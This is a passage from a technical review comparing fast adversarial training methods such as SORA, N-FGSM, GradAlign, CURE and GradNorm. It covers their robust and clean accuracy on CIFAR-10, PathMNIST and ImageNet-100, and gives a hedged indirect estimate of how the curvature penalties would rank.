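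Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA to work with one set of hyperparameters everywhere. On CIFAR-10 it had little advantage in robustness over N-FGSM. With batches of 128 images, SORA reached 48.64% under PGD-10 and N-FGSM reached 48.73%, though SORA's clean accuracy was 0.85 points higher. SORA chose its longest permitted step in almost every batch, so its adjustment to curvature rarely changed the step, and random variation must have produced most of its effect.

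Raising the limit on SORA's step size still lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. With a limit of 1.5ε, SORA reached 83.97% clean accuracy and 45.70% accuracy under PGD-10. With a limit of 2.5ε, it reached 75.87% and 49.36%. Changing the two settings that control its adjustment to curvature made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

The adjustment mattered on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue. SORA's accuracy there was 35.54% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 84.88% on clean images, while N-FGSM's robust accuracy was only 1.90%. N-FGSM did not fail on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but SORA's accuracy was about three points higher under AutoAttack and eight points higher on clean images.

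The PathMNIST comparison favours SORA somewhat, because Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to choose the two curvature settings. They also tried other settings for some competing methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing markedly worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. ELLE stayed robust on PathMNIST but needed more time or memory. Noise alone is evidently not always enough, and a method that responds to curvature can still be worthwhile, even if it does so through the attack rather than a penalty.

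### Where the two penalties would stand

Neither Pan and Yao nor Teymourian and colleagues included the gradient-norm penalty or CURE in their comparisons, so their results don't rank either penalty against current methods under the same conditions. Teymourian and colleagues mention curvature regularisation among second-order methods, but write that none of these belongs to fast adversarial training. That is true of the original CURE but not of FGSM + CURE.

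CURE and GradNorm can be compared indirectly with N-FGSM through GradAlign, which several studies tested. At 8/255, GradAlign's AutoAttack accuracy was 44.5% in 2020, 44.0% in Li and colleagues' study and 44.1% in Li and Yu's. It reached 48.0% in the benchmark, where Pan and Yao combined it with label smoothing and weight averaging. CURE scored 0.3 points below GradAlign under PGD in 2020, and GradNorm scored 1.3 points below it under AutoAttack in 2022. If those gaps carried over to the benchmark, CURE would reach about 47.7% and GradNorm about 46.7%. N-FGSM, at 47.8%, would roughly match CURE and beat GradNorm.

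The estimate assumes that averaging and label smoothing help every penalty equally, which nobody has checked for these two. It is more reliable for time than for accuracy, because both penalties need double backpropagation, while N-FGSM takes no longer than plain FGSM. At 8/255, either penalty would have to be clearly more robust than N-FGSM to justify the extra computation, and no result so far suggests that it is.
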